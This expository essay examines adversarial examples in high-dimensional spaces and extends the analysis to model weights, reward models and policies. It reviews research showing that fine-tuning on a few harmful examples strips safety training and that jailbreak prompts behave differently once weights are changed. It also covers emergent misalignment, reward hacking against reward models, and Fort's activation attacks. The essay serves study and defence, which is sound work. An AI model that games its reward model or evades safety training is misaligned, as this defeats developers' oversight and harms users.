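Salvatore and colleagues argue that the high dimension of these regions is the origin of adversarial inputs, and they support this with a simple model. They replace the region with a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position in the n-dimensional cube, and estimate the mean squared distance from a random point to it as

(n − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²,

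where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-widths and the last term is zero if R exceeds √(d/6). In their example with n = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

The distance from a typical point to an ellipsoid depends on the ellipsoid's size as well as its dimension. A ball of radius 1 has all 3,072 dimensions, but it lies about 21.6 from a typical point, nearly as far as another random point. Even a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the longest change that a budget of 8/255 allows. The regions also cannot each fill most of the cube, because a model cannot assign more than 90% confidence to two classes for the same input. A class's region comes close to most inputs if it is spread throughout the cube, but dimension alone does not guarantee that.

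When a tiny change is enough to reach a class, the samples stay close to the noise and the participation ratio stays high. A search that has to move farther can add more shared structure, which can lower the ratio. Comparing the ratio across networks is therefore partly circular, because it partly remeasures how easily a gradient attack succeeds, and a correlation with robust accuracy is unsurprising.

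The 90% threshold should also lengthen the search when the network is robust. Robust networks typically have 60–70% confidence in the photographs they classify correctly, whereas ordinary networks often have at least 95%, so the threshold selects inputs that are unusually extreme for a robust network.

One of the 18 networks also weakens the claim that robustness requires low dimension. Its robust accuracy was 43%, compared with zero for the ordinary network, but the participation ratios of its classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, so its regions were still very high-dimensional by this measure.

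None of the networks was trained specifically to lower this dimension, so adversarial training could have caused both the lower dimension and the higher robust accuracy. A stronger test would be to train networks to reduce the dimension directly, without using attacked images, and then measure whether their robust accuracy improves.

### Robust accuracy today

All these CIFAR-10 networks take inputs of 3,072 numbers, but their robustness varies widely. They are usually compared on RobustBench, a public leaderboard where each network is tested with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best network on its CIFAR-10 list, which has 98 networks from 2018 to 2024, has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Some of the paper's captions give a range that stops at 64%, which conflicts with its text and with earlier published results.

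The leading network classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, about six points below the best ordinary classifier. Some of that gap comes from differences in network design. Across the whole list, the robust networks' clean accuracy was on average 12 points lower than the best ordinary classifier's, but 7.6 points lower when Bunzel compared them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

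Robust accuracy has improved steadily but slowly. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) noted in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that the best robust accuracy had risen from 44% to 71% in six years. The number of dimensions and the test images stayed the same, so neither can have limited accuracy to 44%. The researchers also found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

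#### Where the curve levels off

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They trained wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted the loss with

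L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they become. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

The group used the formula's best balance of N and D to train a network with a robust accuracy of 74%, a record at the time. Even with unlimited data of perfect quality, the fitted curve levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, whereas the record network took somewhat more than 10²¹. The prediction thus extends the curve by a factor of nearly a billion in computation. It applies to one training method and one family of networks, and a better method could have a different limit.

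Certified defences show a similar slowdown. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, each doubling of the training set improved certified accuracy by less than the one before, and longer training also had diminishing returns. Adding generated data helped, but the benefit eventually faded if the network stayed the same size.

Part of the remaining error on CIFAR-10 may come from attacked images that no longer match their original labels. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy under AutoAttack would also be about 90%. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. The benchmark counts any departure from the original label as an error (the corrupted-instance definition), so a network that labelled every attacked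 image as people do would still score only about 90%.

These results also qualify the argument from human vision. Changes of 8/255 designed against a robust network can alter what people see in a 32 × 32 picture, sometimes even when they have extra time. AutoAttack searched for images that fool the network rather than people, so an attack aimed at people could lower the human figure further.

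## Whether the geometry carries over to weights

A network's weights are also a point in a high-dimensional space, with one dimension per weight, and large language models have billions of weights. If nearly every input lies close to an error, nearly every set of weights might lie close to a set that behaves badly, and a small mistake in training could move the network there. Part of the geometry carries over in an even stronger form. But training follows a different gradient from an attack, and this affects which nearby weights it reaches.

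### Small changes to many weights

For one fixed input x, a small change δ to the weights θ changes the output by approximately

f(x, θ + δ) − f(x, θ) ≈ ∇_θ f(x, θ) · δ.

The linear account of adversarial inputs can be applied to weights instead of pixels. With p weights, a change chosen to raise the output can be up to √p times as effective as a random change of the same size. For a model with 7 billion weights, √p is about 84,000, compared with 388 for the pixel values of a 224 × 224 colour image.

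The random two-layer ReLU network from the earlier proofs, with 3,072 inputs and 100,000 hidden units, has about 307 million weights in its hidden layer. Bringing a typical output to zero requires changing the input by about 2% of its length, but the hidden-layer weights by only 0.006% of theirs. This weight change shifts the input to each active hidden unit by less than 0.005, compared with a typical size of 1, so almost no unit switches on or off and the linear approximation holds.

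The change alters the output for an unrelated input by only about 1% as much as for the targeted input, so tests on other inputs would probably miss it.

### Random weights and rare failures

Concentration of measure applies to random weights too. Suppose the p weights are independent standard normal values, so the weight vector has a length of about √p. Take any set of weight vectors with total probability 10⁻⁹, such as those that fail in some particular way. By the isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions, at least half of all random draws lie within 6 units of this set, and 99.9% lie within 9. For 7 billion weights, 6 units is about 0.007% of a typical draw's length.

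This result covers typical random draws, and trained weights are not typical. Gan and Isola (2026) point out in *Neural Thickets* that the chance of randomly guessing a billion weights that behave like ChatGPT must be astronomically small. The theorem allows a small share of exceptions, which could include all the useful networks.

The bad set may also have a probability far below one in a billion. For example, a random weight vector has no negative entries with probability 2⁻ᵖ. Reaching such a vector from a typical draw means raising every negative weight to zero, a change of about 0.71√p, or 71% of the vector's length. But if a behaviour only requires k independent linear combinations of the weights to equal zero, a typical draw is about √k away from it, however large p is. The distance to a behaviour therefore depends on how many conditions it places on the weights.

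### Any target near a wide random network

*Any Target Function Exists in a Neighborhood* (Amari, 2020) gives an elementary proof that a small change to a wide random network can make it fit any labels on a fixed number of training examples. In the simplest case, the network has one hidden layer of p units, and training changes only the output weights v. Their starting values v₀ are random with variance 1/p, so the vector v₀ has length about 1.

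1. Put the hidden units' outputs for the n training examples in a matrix X with n rows and p columns. The network's outputs are then Xv.
2. Let e be the difference between the desired outputs and the starting outputs Xv₀. A change Δv produces the desired outputs if XΔv = e.
3. The shortest change that does this is Δv = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹e.
4. Each entry of XXᵀ is a sum of p products, so the matrix grows in proportion to p and its inverse shrinks as 1/p. Each weight therefore changes by about 1/p, and Δv has a length of about 1/√p.

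The required change also grows with the number of examples. If the hidden outputs have a typical size of 1 and are uncorrelated between examples, correcting an error of about 1 on each of n examples takes a change of length √(n/p), where p is the number of hidden units. For 100 examples and a million hidden units, this is 1% of the length of v₀.

Random weights lie close to weights that give the training examples other labels, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. The training examples define n directions in weight space, and a random weight vector has only a small component along each. Producing other labels also takes only a small component along each, so a small change to the weights is enough. Amari extends the argument to networks in which every layer can change.

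The theorem restricts only the size of the labels, so it covers random labels as well as correct ones. Fitting random labels usually requires a larger change to the weights, because similar inputs no longer share a label and each example needs its own correction. The "target function" in the title is only a list of outputs for the training examples, so the theorem doesn't determine the network's outputs on other inputs.

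Because a solution is so close, the gradient of each output hardly changes on the way there, and training behaves almost like linear regression. Researchers call this lazy training. Amari credits the underlying result to Jacot and colleagues (2018), and notes that his argument fails once n exceeds roughly √p, or about 1,000 examples for a million hidden units. Language model pretraining is far outside this range. OLMo-2-7B, one of the models studied in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), processed about 3.9 trillion tokens in its first training stage, more than 500 for each of its weights. Fine-tuning a large model on a few examples comes closer to the theorem's conditions, although it starts from trained weights instead of random ones.

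### Directions that training ignores

Linear regression shows why a bad solution can be close without training reaching it. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights and 100 training examples, each a list of 1,000 random values with a typical size of 1. The examples determine the weights in 100 directions. Moving the weights in any of the other 900 directions leaves every training prediction unchanged.

If the weight vector has length 1, predictions also have a typical size of 1. A new input is about 31.6 long, and its component in the 900 free directions is about 30 long. Moving the weights by 0.1 along that component changes the prediction by 3, three times its typical size, without changing the training error. Weights that fit the data perfectly but fail badly on this input are therefore only a tenth of the weight vector's length away.

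Gradient descent from zero never moves towards them. The gradient of the squared error is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its prediction error and a constant. Every step therefore stays within the 100 dimensions that the training inputs span. The same is true when training on small random batches, because each batch's gradient is also a sum of this kind.

If training starts from random weights instead, the weights' components in the free directions keep their initial values. This happens in Amari's model and in two-layer networks trained on data in a low-dimensional subspace.

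A model that stays out of the free directions avoids the disastrous weights nearby but can still predict poorly. If the labels come from a true weight vector in a random direction, the 100 examples capture only about a tenth of its squared length, so the trained model explains only about 10% of the variation in the labels of new inputs.

The result also depends on the optimizer. Adam, a common choice for neural networks, rescales the step for each weight separately. Its first step moves every weight by the same amount, in the direction opposite to the sign of that weight's gradient. This is the fast gradient sign method applied to weights, but used to reduce the loss rather than increase it. In the regression example, the part of that step in the 900 free directions is about 57% as long as the whole step. But this part isn't chosen to change the prediction on the new input, so it typically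 changes that prediction by only a thirtieth as much as a movement of the same length chosen to do so.

### Training from perfect weights

Training can create errors even when it includes no search for them. Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this on the concentric spheres with their quadratic network, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid. They started the network with all its coefficients in the correct range, so it made no errors on either sphere. It gave points on the inner sphere a probability of 0.0016 of being outer points, and points on the outer sphere a probability of 0.9994.

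Cross-entropy keeps falling as correct answers become more confident, so the loss was still above zero and training continued to change the weights. The average loss on test data fell, but the worst-case loss rose sharply and more and more coefficients became wrong. After 1,000 training steps, an attack could find errors again. Gilmer and colleagues say this happened because the average loss does not directly track accuracy.

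A rough calculation shows that one wrong coefficient barely changes the average loss. Suppose all 500 coefficients are 0.8 and one rises to 1.1. At a typical point on the inner sphere, the network's weighted sum rises by 0.3/500, or 0.0006, while the distance to the decision threshold is 0.2. The network now misclassifies inner points close to that coefficient's axis, but random training points almost never fall there.

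The free directions in the regression example are exactly flat, so the gradient has no component along them. In the quadratic network, the corresponding directions are only nearly flat, so small gradients along them can add up over many steps. This drift is not inevitable, since the same kind of network reached correct coefficients starting from random weights when it had unlimited fresh data.

### Intrinsic dimension

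*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) introduced a way to estimate how many conditions a task places on the weights. Researchers pick d random directions at the starting weights and train the network only within the subspace those directions span. They repeat this with larger values of d until the network performs well enough, and that value of d is the task's intrinsic dimension.

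In the regression example, a random subspace generally needs 100 dimensions to satisfy the 100 conditions that the training data impose. The 2018 paper's toy problem became solvable at 10 dimensions.

Adapting a pretrained language model can require changing its weights along very few dimensions. Gan and Isola cite work by Aghajanyan and colleagues in which fine-tuning often succeeded within a small random subspace, and work by Morris and colleagues (2026) in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 parameters. If unwanted behaviours also place few conditions on the weights, they could be just as close to the pretrained weights.

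These measurements depend partly on how well training searches the subspace. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that training may fail to find a solution that a subspace contains, for example because of a poor learning rate. Its estimate is the smallest d for which at least three of the next five dimensions tested match the full network's training loss, within a chosen tolerance. A poor optimizer can therefore make the estimate too high, and a loose tolerance can make it too low. In the same experiments, networks that were trained further after most of their weights were removed often reached a low loss with fewer adjustable weights than the random subspaces needed.

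### Task solutions around pretrained models

Gan and Isola looked for useful weights near pretrained ones without using gradients. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight of Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and measured the share of random changes that raised the score on a task by at least a given margin. This share grew steadily with model size, and on some tasks most random changes helped. Changes that helped with one task often hurt performance on others.

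They also built a training method from these random changes. It draws thousands of them, keeps those that score best on a small set of examples, and takes a vote among the resulting models for each answer. With 5,000 changes and 50 voting models, a vision-language model's accuracy on questions about pictures rose from 56.6% to 69.0%. The method barely worked for very small models and failed for untrained ones.

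Part of the gain is superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points of one model's improvement came from putting correct answers in the expected format, and 12.3 came from correcting wrong answers. Voting also helped a great deal, since 50 changes together were much more effective than the best one alone.

The length of the random changes is a poor guide to how close the nearest improvement is. For a model with 7 billion weights, noise of 0.005 per weight has a total length of about 420. If 1% of such changes produced a given improvement and the boundary of the improved region were flat, the nearest improved weights would be only 0.012 away, according to the formula that Ford and colleagues used for noisy images. Gan and Isola did not test whether the boundary is flat, so this distance is only an illustration.

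Gröger and colleagues compared random search with gradient training. For 18 language models and nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or applying a letter cipher, they trained one vector per layer and added it to the model's hidden state for every input. They measured how far they could scale or rotate these vectors without losing the behaviour. Typically, half the effect survived a rotation of up to 50 degrees, or a change in length to between 0.61 and 1.86 times the original.

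Next, the researchers ran a random search of 300 weight changes for each behaviour and kept the best 20. In the quarter of cases where the vectors tolerated the least change, the search never found weights that improved the behaviour on new examples. In the quarter with the most tolerance, it succeeded 17% of the time. For the three behaviours with the least tolerance, it failed in every model, even though they had first trained vectors for these behaviours by gradient descent.

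Random search can therefore miss behaviours that gradient training reaches. The evidence that tolerance explains the difference is moderate. Gröger and colleagues measured tolerance in the hidden states but searched the weights, and tolerance and success had a correlation of 0.43 in the eight models where the search found anything.

### Changes to safety-tuned models

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety training survives random changes to a model's weights. They studied four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna. They moved each model's weights in random directions by up to half the length of the weights in each layer, and counted how many of 80 harmful requests it failed to refuse.

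Each model stayed about as safe as the original over a range of changes to its weights, which Peng and colleagues call a "safety basin". Beyond that range, its refusal rate dropped abruptly. But performance on questions about mathematics, history and policy declined gradually as the changes grew.

Fine-tuning easily broke the same protection. After training on only ten harmful examples, LLaMA2 complied with 85.2% of 520 harmful requests, up from 0.2%. For Vicuna, the figure rose from 2.5% to 89.2%. LLaMA2's rate stayed at 0.2% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones, so the data determined whether the model left the basin.

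The two results are compatible because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction of fine-tuning. In a space of 7 billion dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.00001. A random change can therefore be very large and barely move the model towards the harmful weights, so a wide basin in random directions is little evidence of how close those weights are. Random noise misses adversarial inputs for the same reason.

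*AsFT* (2025) describes the basin of safe weights as wide along the line between a model's weights before and after safety training, but narrow along directions that lead to harmful behaviour. The paper also stresses that these two kinds of direction are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 10⁻⁴, compared with about 10⁻³ for random directions. The difference in width matters more than these angles, which are all within a tenth of a degree of a right angle.

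Adversarial prompts were less stable under changes to the weights than the safety training itself. Four of six published prompts meant to make LLaMA2 comply with harmful requests worked on the original weights. Slight changes to the weights made some models much harder to fool with these prompts. Peng and colleagues suggest changing the weights at random before each answer as a simple defence, but warn that attackers could design prompts that work on many altered versions.

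### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the training examples do not cover. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on other subjects. The model could in principle learn to behave badly only on the narrow subject, which raises the question of whether training reaches the broad solution before the narrow one.

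In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fit the training data equally well and was better aligned on other subjects. This is evidence that ordinary schedules tend to reach broadly misaligned weights, but it does not show that narrower solutions are far away, because all the runs used similar searches.

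In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's internal response to each test prompt was, before fine-tuning, from its average response to the training prompts. The greater the distance, the less harmful the answers tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set. They report that other researchers consider broad misalignment easier to induce than misalignment on a single task, but their own results suggest that "broad" needs qualifying.

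That figure probably overstates how well distance predicts individual answers. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation, and reported the layer with the best correlation in each model. They also found similar correlations in many other layers, so the trend does not depend on that choice alone.

Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. The models had no single direction for misalignment. In one model, the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

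*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) offers another reason for caution. Training a misaligned model on a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to realign it almost immediately and make it resist becoming misaligned again. This was largely due to differences in the length of the training responses. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. Short fine-tuning runs could therefore produce either behaviour, and response length, a superficial feature of the data, affected how easily training moved the models between them.

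### Whether training is an adversary

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argues against thinking of training as an adversary. Unlike a hacker looking for a system's weakest point, the mathematical rules behind training do not respond to anyone's plans. Pope also thinks large pretrained models have made it much easier to use limited examples to teach a system what its designers intended.

Critics accept that the training rules are neutral, but argue that training selects any network that scores well on the data, and that the resulting network could still act against its designers. They also disagree with Pope about how many combinations of data and loss function would produce a system that shares its designers' aims.

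The regression example supports Pope's description of the gradient, which does not move the weights along 900 directions that contain disastrous solutions. An attacker with access to the weights would move them directly toward those solutions. But in the spheres experiment, the same neutrality let errors appear in a network that had none, so training can lead to bad solutions even when the gradient does not favor them. Emergent misalignment is a similar case in a large model, where training on harmful examples in one subject can produce harmful answers in others without anyone aiming for them.

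In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial inputs and AI alignment, Zack Davis describes a related disagreement from 2018 between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about the functions that training produces. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learned, meaning inputs that look ordinary but get the wrong label. He did not expect any realistic amount of extra computing power to remove them. Christiano thought that classifying every slightly changed image correctly only takes a larger model and more data, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

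Davis leans cautiously towards Christiano's view because of an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. They built adversarial images against networks trained to resist attack, changing 224 × 224 pictures by an ℓ2 distance of up to 30, compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two ordinary photographs. These changes altered people's answers as well as the networks', while random changes of the same size had no effect on people. The networks had apparently learned categories close to human ones.

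The experiment can also support a more pessimistic conclusion. If human judgement has surprising weak points, a model that matches it perfectly will share them. On CIFAR-10, larger networks and more data have raised robust accuracy, as Christiano predicted, but the compute projected to reach human performance is enormous.

Pope and Yudkowsky can both be right about their main points, since a neutral training process can produce a function with errors that only an intensive search would find. The practical risk then depends on whether anything searches for those errors. Davis gives the example of a function that judges whether an AI system's actions look good. The function could judge almost every ordinary action correctly and still be unsafe as the target of a powerful search for high-scoring actions.

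## Whether the geometry carries over to a policy's outputs

A reward model scores how good an AI system's outputs look. Developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, and use its scores to train a policy, which is any model that produces outputs or actions. The policy's output is therefore the reward model's input. If reward models have adversarial inputs, as image classifiers do, a policy could produce one and get a high score for a bad answer, which researchers call reward hacking.

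### The size of an output

A language model outputs tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token takes log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, and a 500-token answer takes about 8,300 bits. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values of 8 bits each, or about 24,600 bits. A text reaches that size at about 1,480 tokens, so the space of possible long answers is about as large as the space of possible small images.

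Both figures count every possible input, including gibberish and static. The text a policy writes varies much less. If its choice at each step is equivalent to picking from four equally likely tokens, each token adds 2 bits, and 500 tokens add up to 1,000 bits.

Text also has no equivalent of an invisible change to an image, because the smallest change to a text replaces a whole token, while a pixel can change by one step in 255. The simplest distance between two texts of equal length is therefore the number of positions where their tokens differ.

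### Concentration for token sequences

Suppose the n tokens of a text are independent random draws. Let A be the set of texts that fool the scorer, meaning they get a high score although people would judge them bad, and suppose A has a probability of 1%. For any text, let D be the smallest number of tokens one must change to put it in A.

1. Changing one token changes D by at most 1.
2. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, covers any quantity with this property. The chance that D falls t or more below its average is at most e^(−2t²/n), and the same limit holds for t or more above the average.
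3. D is zero for every text in A, so it falls from its average m all the way to zero with a probability of at least 1%. Hence 0.01 ≤ e^(−2m²/n), which gives m ≤ √(n · ln(100)/2). For n = 1,000, this is 48.
4. By the same inequality, at most 1% of texts have a D that is 48 or more above the average.

At least 99% of 1,000-token texts can therefore be turned into one that fools the scorer by changing at most 96 tokens. The share of tokens that has to change shrinks as the text gets longer, from 31 out of 100 to 304 out of 10,000, as it does for other inputs with independent coordinates.

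No general proof could improve much on these numbers. Suppose each token is equally likely to come from either half of the vocabulary, and the scorer wrongly gives high scores to the 1% of texts with the most tokens from the first half. In 1,000 tokens, that count averages 500 with a standard deviation of 15.8, so those texts have about 537 or more. A text in the bottom 1% has about 463 or fewer, so at least 74 of its tokens must change before it gets a high score.

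### Whether real text meets the assumptions

The result can fail completely when tokens depend on each other, as they do in real text. Suppose a policy answers in English 99% of the time and in French 1% of the time, and only the French answers fool the scorer. The fooling texts again have a probability of 1%, but turning an English answer into one of them means replacing nearly every token.

A version of the theorem still holds for language models, because their random choices are independent even though their tokens are not. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token, and the software draws a fresh random number to pick one, so a text of 1,000 tokens depends on 1,000 random numbers. In at least 99% of runs, changing at most 96 of those numbers would have produced a fooling text. But changing one number can alter every later token. If the first token determines the language,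 changing the first number can turn an English answer into a French one. This version of the theorem therefore limits how many of the policy's random choices would have to be changed, but not how different the resulting text would be.

The algorithm of Etesami and colleagues for independent coordinates could in principle find these interventions, overriding about 96 of the 1,000 choices on average.

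Even if tokens are independent, changing 96 of them can rewrite a text, and a single "not" can reverse its meaning. The theorem therefore does not show that a good answer and the nearby fooling answer would look alike to a reader. This matters less for reward hacking than for an attack on a photograph, because the policy does not have to keep its answer close to any original.

The assumption that 1% of texts fool the scorer is hard to justify. If the share is one in a billion, the limit rises from 96 changes to 150. If the share is below about 10⁻⁷⁸⁷, the limit exceeds 1,000 changes and rules out nothing. Such a small share is conceivable because there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of this length.

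A rare failure can still be only a few token changes away. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 equally likely tokens and the scorer is fooled by any text that opens with one particular five-token phrase. Only 10⁻²⁵ of texts then fool the scorer, but changing at most five tokens turns any text into one of them. As with weights, the distance to a failure depends mainly on how many conditions must hold for it to occur.

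### Sampling compared with gradient search

Whether a policy finds text that fools the reward model depends on how training searches for high-scoring outputs. A gradient attack follows the slope of the score, whereas reinforcement learning normally uses only the score. The policy samples outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An output with probability q appears about once in 1/q samples, so a fooling text with a one-in-a-billion probability would take about a billion samples to find.

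The same factor appears in the training gradient. Suppose a policy takes some option with probability q, which depends on an adjustable number z through q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the option earns r more than the alternative, the slope of the expected reward with respect to z is

q(1 − q)r.

For q = 10%, this is 0.09r, and for q of one in a billion it is about 10⁻⁹r. Training therefore barely moves the policy towards an option it almost never takes, unless the reward is enormous. A gradient attack on the scorer has no factor of q, because it does not depend on the policy sampling the input.

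Partial credit can make rare outputs much easier to reach. Random sampling would need about 10²⁵ tries to produce the five-token phrase. If each correct token raises the score on its own, a search that finds one token at a time needs at most 500,000 tries.

Reinforcement learning benefits in the same way. Suppose a trick combines nine features, each of which appears independently in 10% of answers. All nine then appear together in one answer in a billion. If each feature raises the score by itself, training can reinforce it using the tenth of answers that contain it. Once every feature appears in half of the answers, the whole trick appears in one answer in 512. If only the full combination raises the score, training gets no signal until the policy produces it by chance.

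#### A budget for policies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually limits how far a policy can move from its starting point. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give the standard objective, which is to maximize the average of

R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here R(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the policy, and π₀ is the policy before this training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the policy's output probabilities have changed, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

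The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(R/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If one response scores 10β more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 22,000. A one-in-a-billion response must score about 20.7β more than the others to become as common as all of them combined.

A policy that produces only responses that originally had a total probability of q must have a divergence of at least ln(1/q). The divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token. At an average of 0.1 per token, a 50-token response has a total divergence of 5, which allows behaviour that originally had a probability of 1 in 148. A 500-token response has a total of 50, which allows behaviour that originally had a probability of 2 × 10⁻²². A fixed allowance per token therefore permits much rarer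 exploits in longer outputs, just as a fixed change per pixel permits a larger total change in larger images. Training would still have to find an exploit that the objective allows.

### Adversarial policies

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used simulated sport to test directly whether one policy's outputs can act as adversarial inputs to another. They trained adversaries against victims, robot players that had practised for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps against earlier versions of their opponents. The adversaries trained for only 20 million steps and had no access to the victims' weights. An adversary could influence what its victim observed only by moving its own body.

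In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner now won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker, although it did worse than before against the normal one. The adversarial blocker had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it.

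Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games. As with images, unusual inputs did little harm here unless a search had selected them. This pattern was weaker in a penalty shoot-out, where random and limp opponents won 30% to 50% of games against some victims.

#### The effect of dimension

Gleave and colleagues also tested whether a victim is more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of the numbers the victim observes. They compared two kinds of body in a sumo game. A humanoid's joint positions take 24 numbers to describe, and a four-legged "ant" takes 15. The adversary won much less often as an ant, and the researchers took this as support for the hypothesis.

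One comparison between two bodies is weak evidence about the effect of dimension, because a four-legged robot is presumably harder to topple than a two-legged one, whatever its opponent observes. The linear account of adversarial inputs would also predict only a small effect, since √(24/15) is about 1.26. The adversary's win rate ranged from 45% to 88% across three humanoid victims, even though the number of dimensions was the same for all three. Against two of them, it did worse than the best normal opponents.

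An experiment in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that the range of situations in training matters too. A robot could see a human whose position was irrelevant to its task, yet the human's movements could make it fail. When the human walked in random directions during training, changing course every 5 to 15 steps, the effect disappeared. The robot's observations still had the same number of dimensions, and its network kept substantial weights on the human's position, so it had not learned to ignore the human. The paper's hypothesis is that the robot had learned to respond correctly across a broad range of observations.

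Dimension could still matter indirectly, because a larger space is harder to cover. A grid with ten values per coordinate has a billion times as many points in 24 dimensions as in 15. According to the paper, broad coverage may be infeasible in more complex settings.

#### What the adversary can observe

How fast an adversary trains depends heavily on what it can observe about its target. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against 20 agents in a football video game. Some adversaries saw only the game, while others also saw the activations inside the target's network. The second group did as well after 5 million steps as the first did after 50 million, and ended up stronger.

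The game and the available actions were the same for all of them, so the extra information alone made the search about ten times faster. Casper and colleagues liken the ordinary kind of adversary to a gradient-free search through a classifier's inputs. Similarly, a policy in standard RLHF receives a score for each response but no information about how the reward model computed it.

### Bits in and bits out

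Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, proposes that models are vulnerable because their input spaces are so much larger than their output spaces. A reward model has this mismatch, since it reduces thousands of bits to one number. An image classifier typically has 10 to 1,000 labels, so researchers cannot make its output space very large. A language model can produce texts of any length, which allowed Fort to vary the sizes of both the input and output spaces.

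The attack changes activations, the vectors of numbers with which a language model represents each token internally. An attacker who controls the vectors of the first a tokens of a random text tries to make the model continue with t random tokens, every one exactly as chosen. Each attempt takes up to 300 steps of gradient descent. Fort found that the longest continuation an attacker can force half the time grows in proportion to a:

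t_max = κ · a.

The multiplier κ is the number of output tokens that one input token's activations can control. If the vector for each token has d numbers of p bits and the vocabulary has V tokens, the attacker uses

χ = d · p / (κ · log₂V)

input bits for each output bit. Fort calls χ the attack resistance. All the models stored their activations with 16 bits per number.

| Model | Numbers per activation vector | Output tokens controlled per input token (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
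|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

The attack also works when other text separates the attacked token from the continuation. On the smallest Pythia model, inserting 100 tokens between them made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens in between, one token's activations still controlled about 8 output tokens.

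Part of the law follows from counting. An attacker who controls B input bits can select at most 2^B continuations, so forcing any desired continuation takes at least one input bit per output bit. The resulting limit on the continuation's length grows in proportion to a, whatever the model. Fort found that gradient search reaches a fairly steady share of this limit, about 4% to 7% for the Pythia models.

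Dimension alone does not determine the result. Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1.5 and Phi-1 all have vectors of 2,048 numbers, but κ is three times as high for Pythia-1.4B as for Phi-1, so the difference must come from training or design.

#### Replacing tokens

A policy chooses the tokens that a reward model scores but cannot freely set the reward model's activations, so Fort's second attack is closer to the policy's situation. This attack replaces the first tokens of a text one at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. On the smallest Pythia model, it needed about 8 input tokens for each output token it forced.

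Input and output tokens have the same number of bits, so this is about 8 input bits per output bit, compared with 21.7 for the activation attack on the same model. The two figures are fairly close, given that one token's activations nominally hold over 500 times as many bits as the token itself. Fort takes the similarity as evidence that the number of bits an attacker controls matters more than the type of attack, and suspects that the models don't use all 16 bits of each activation.

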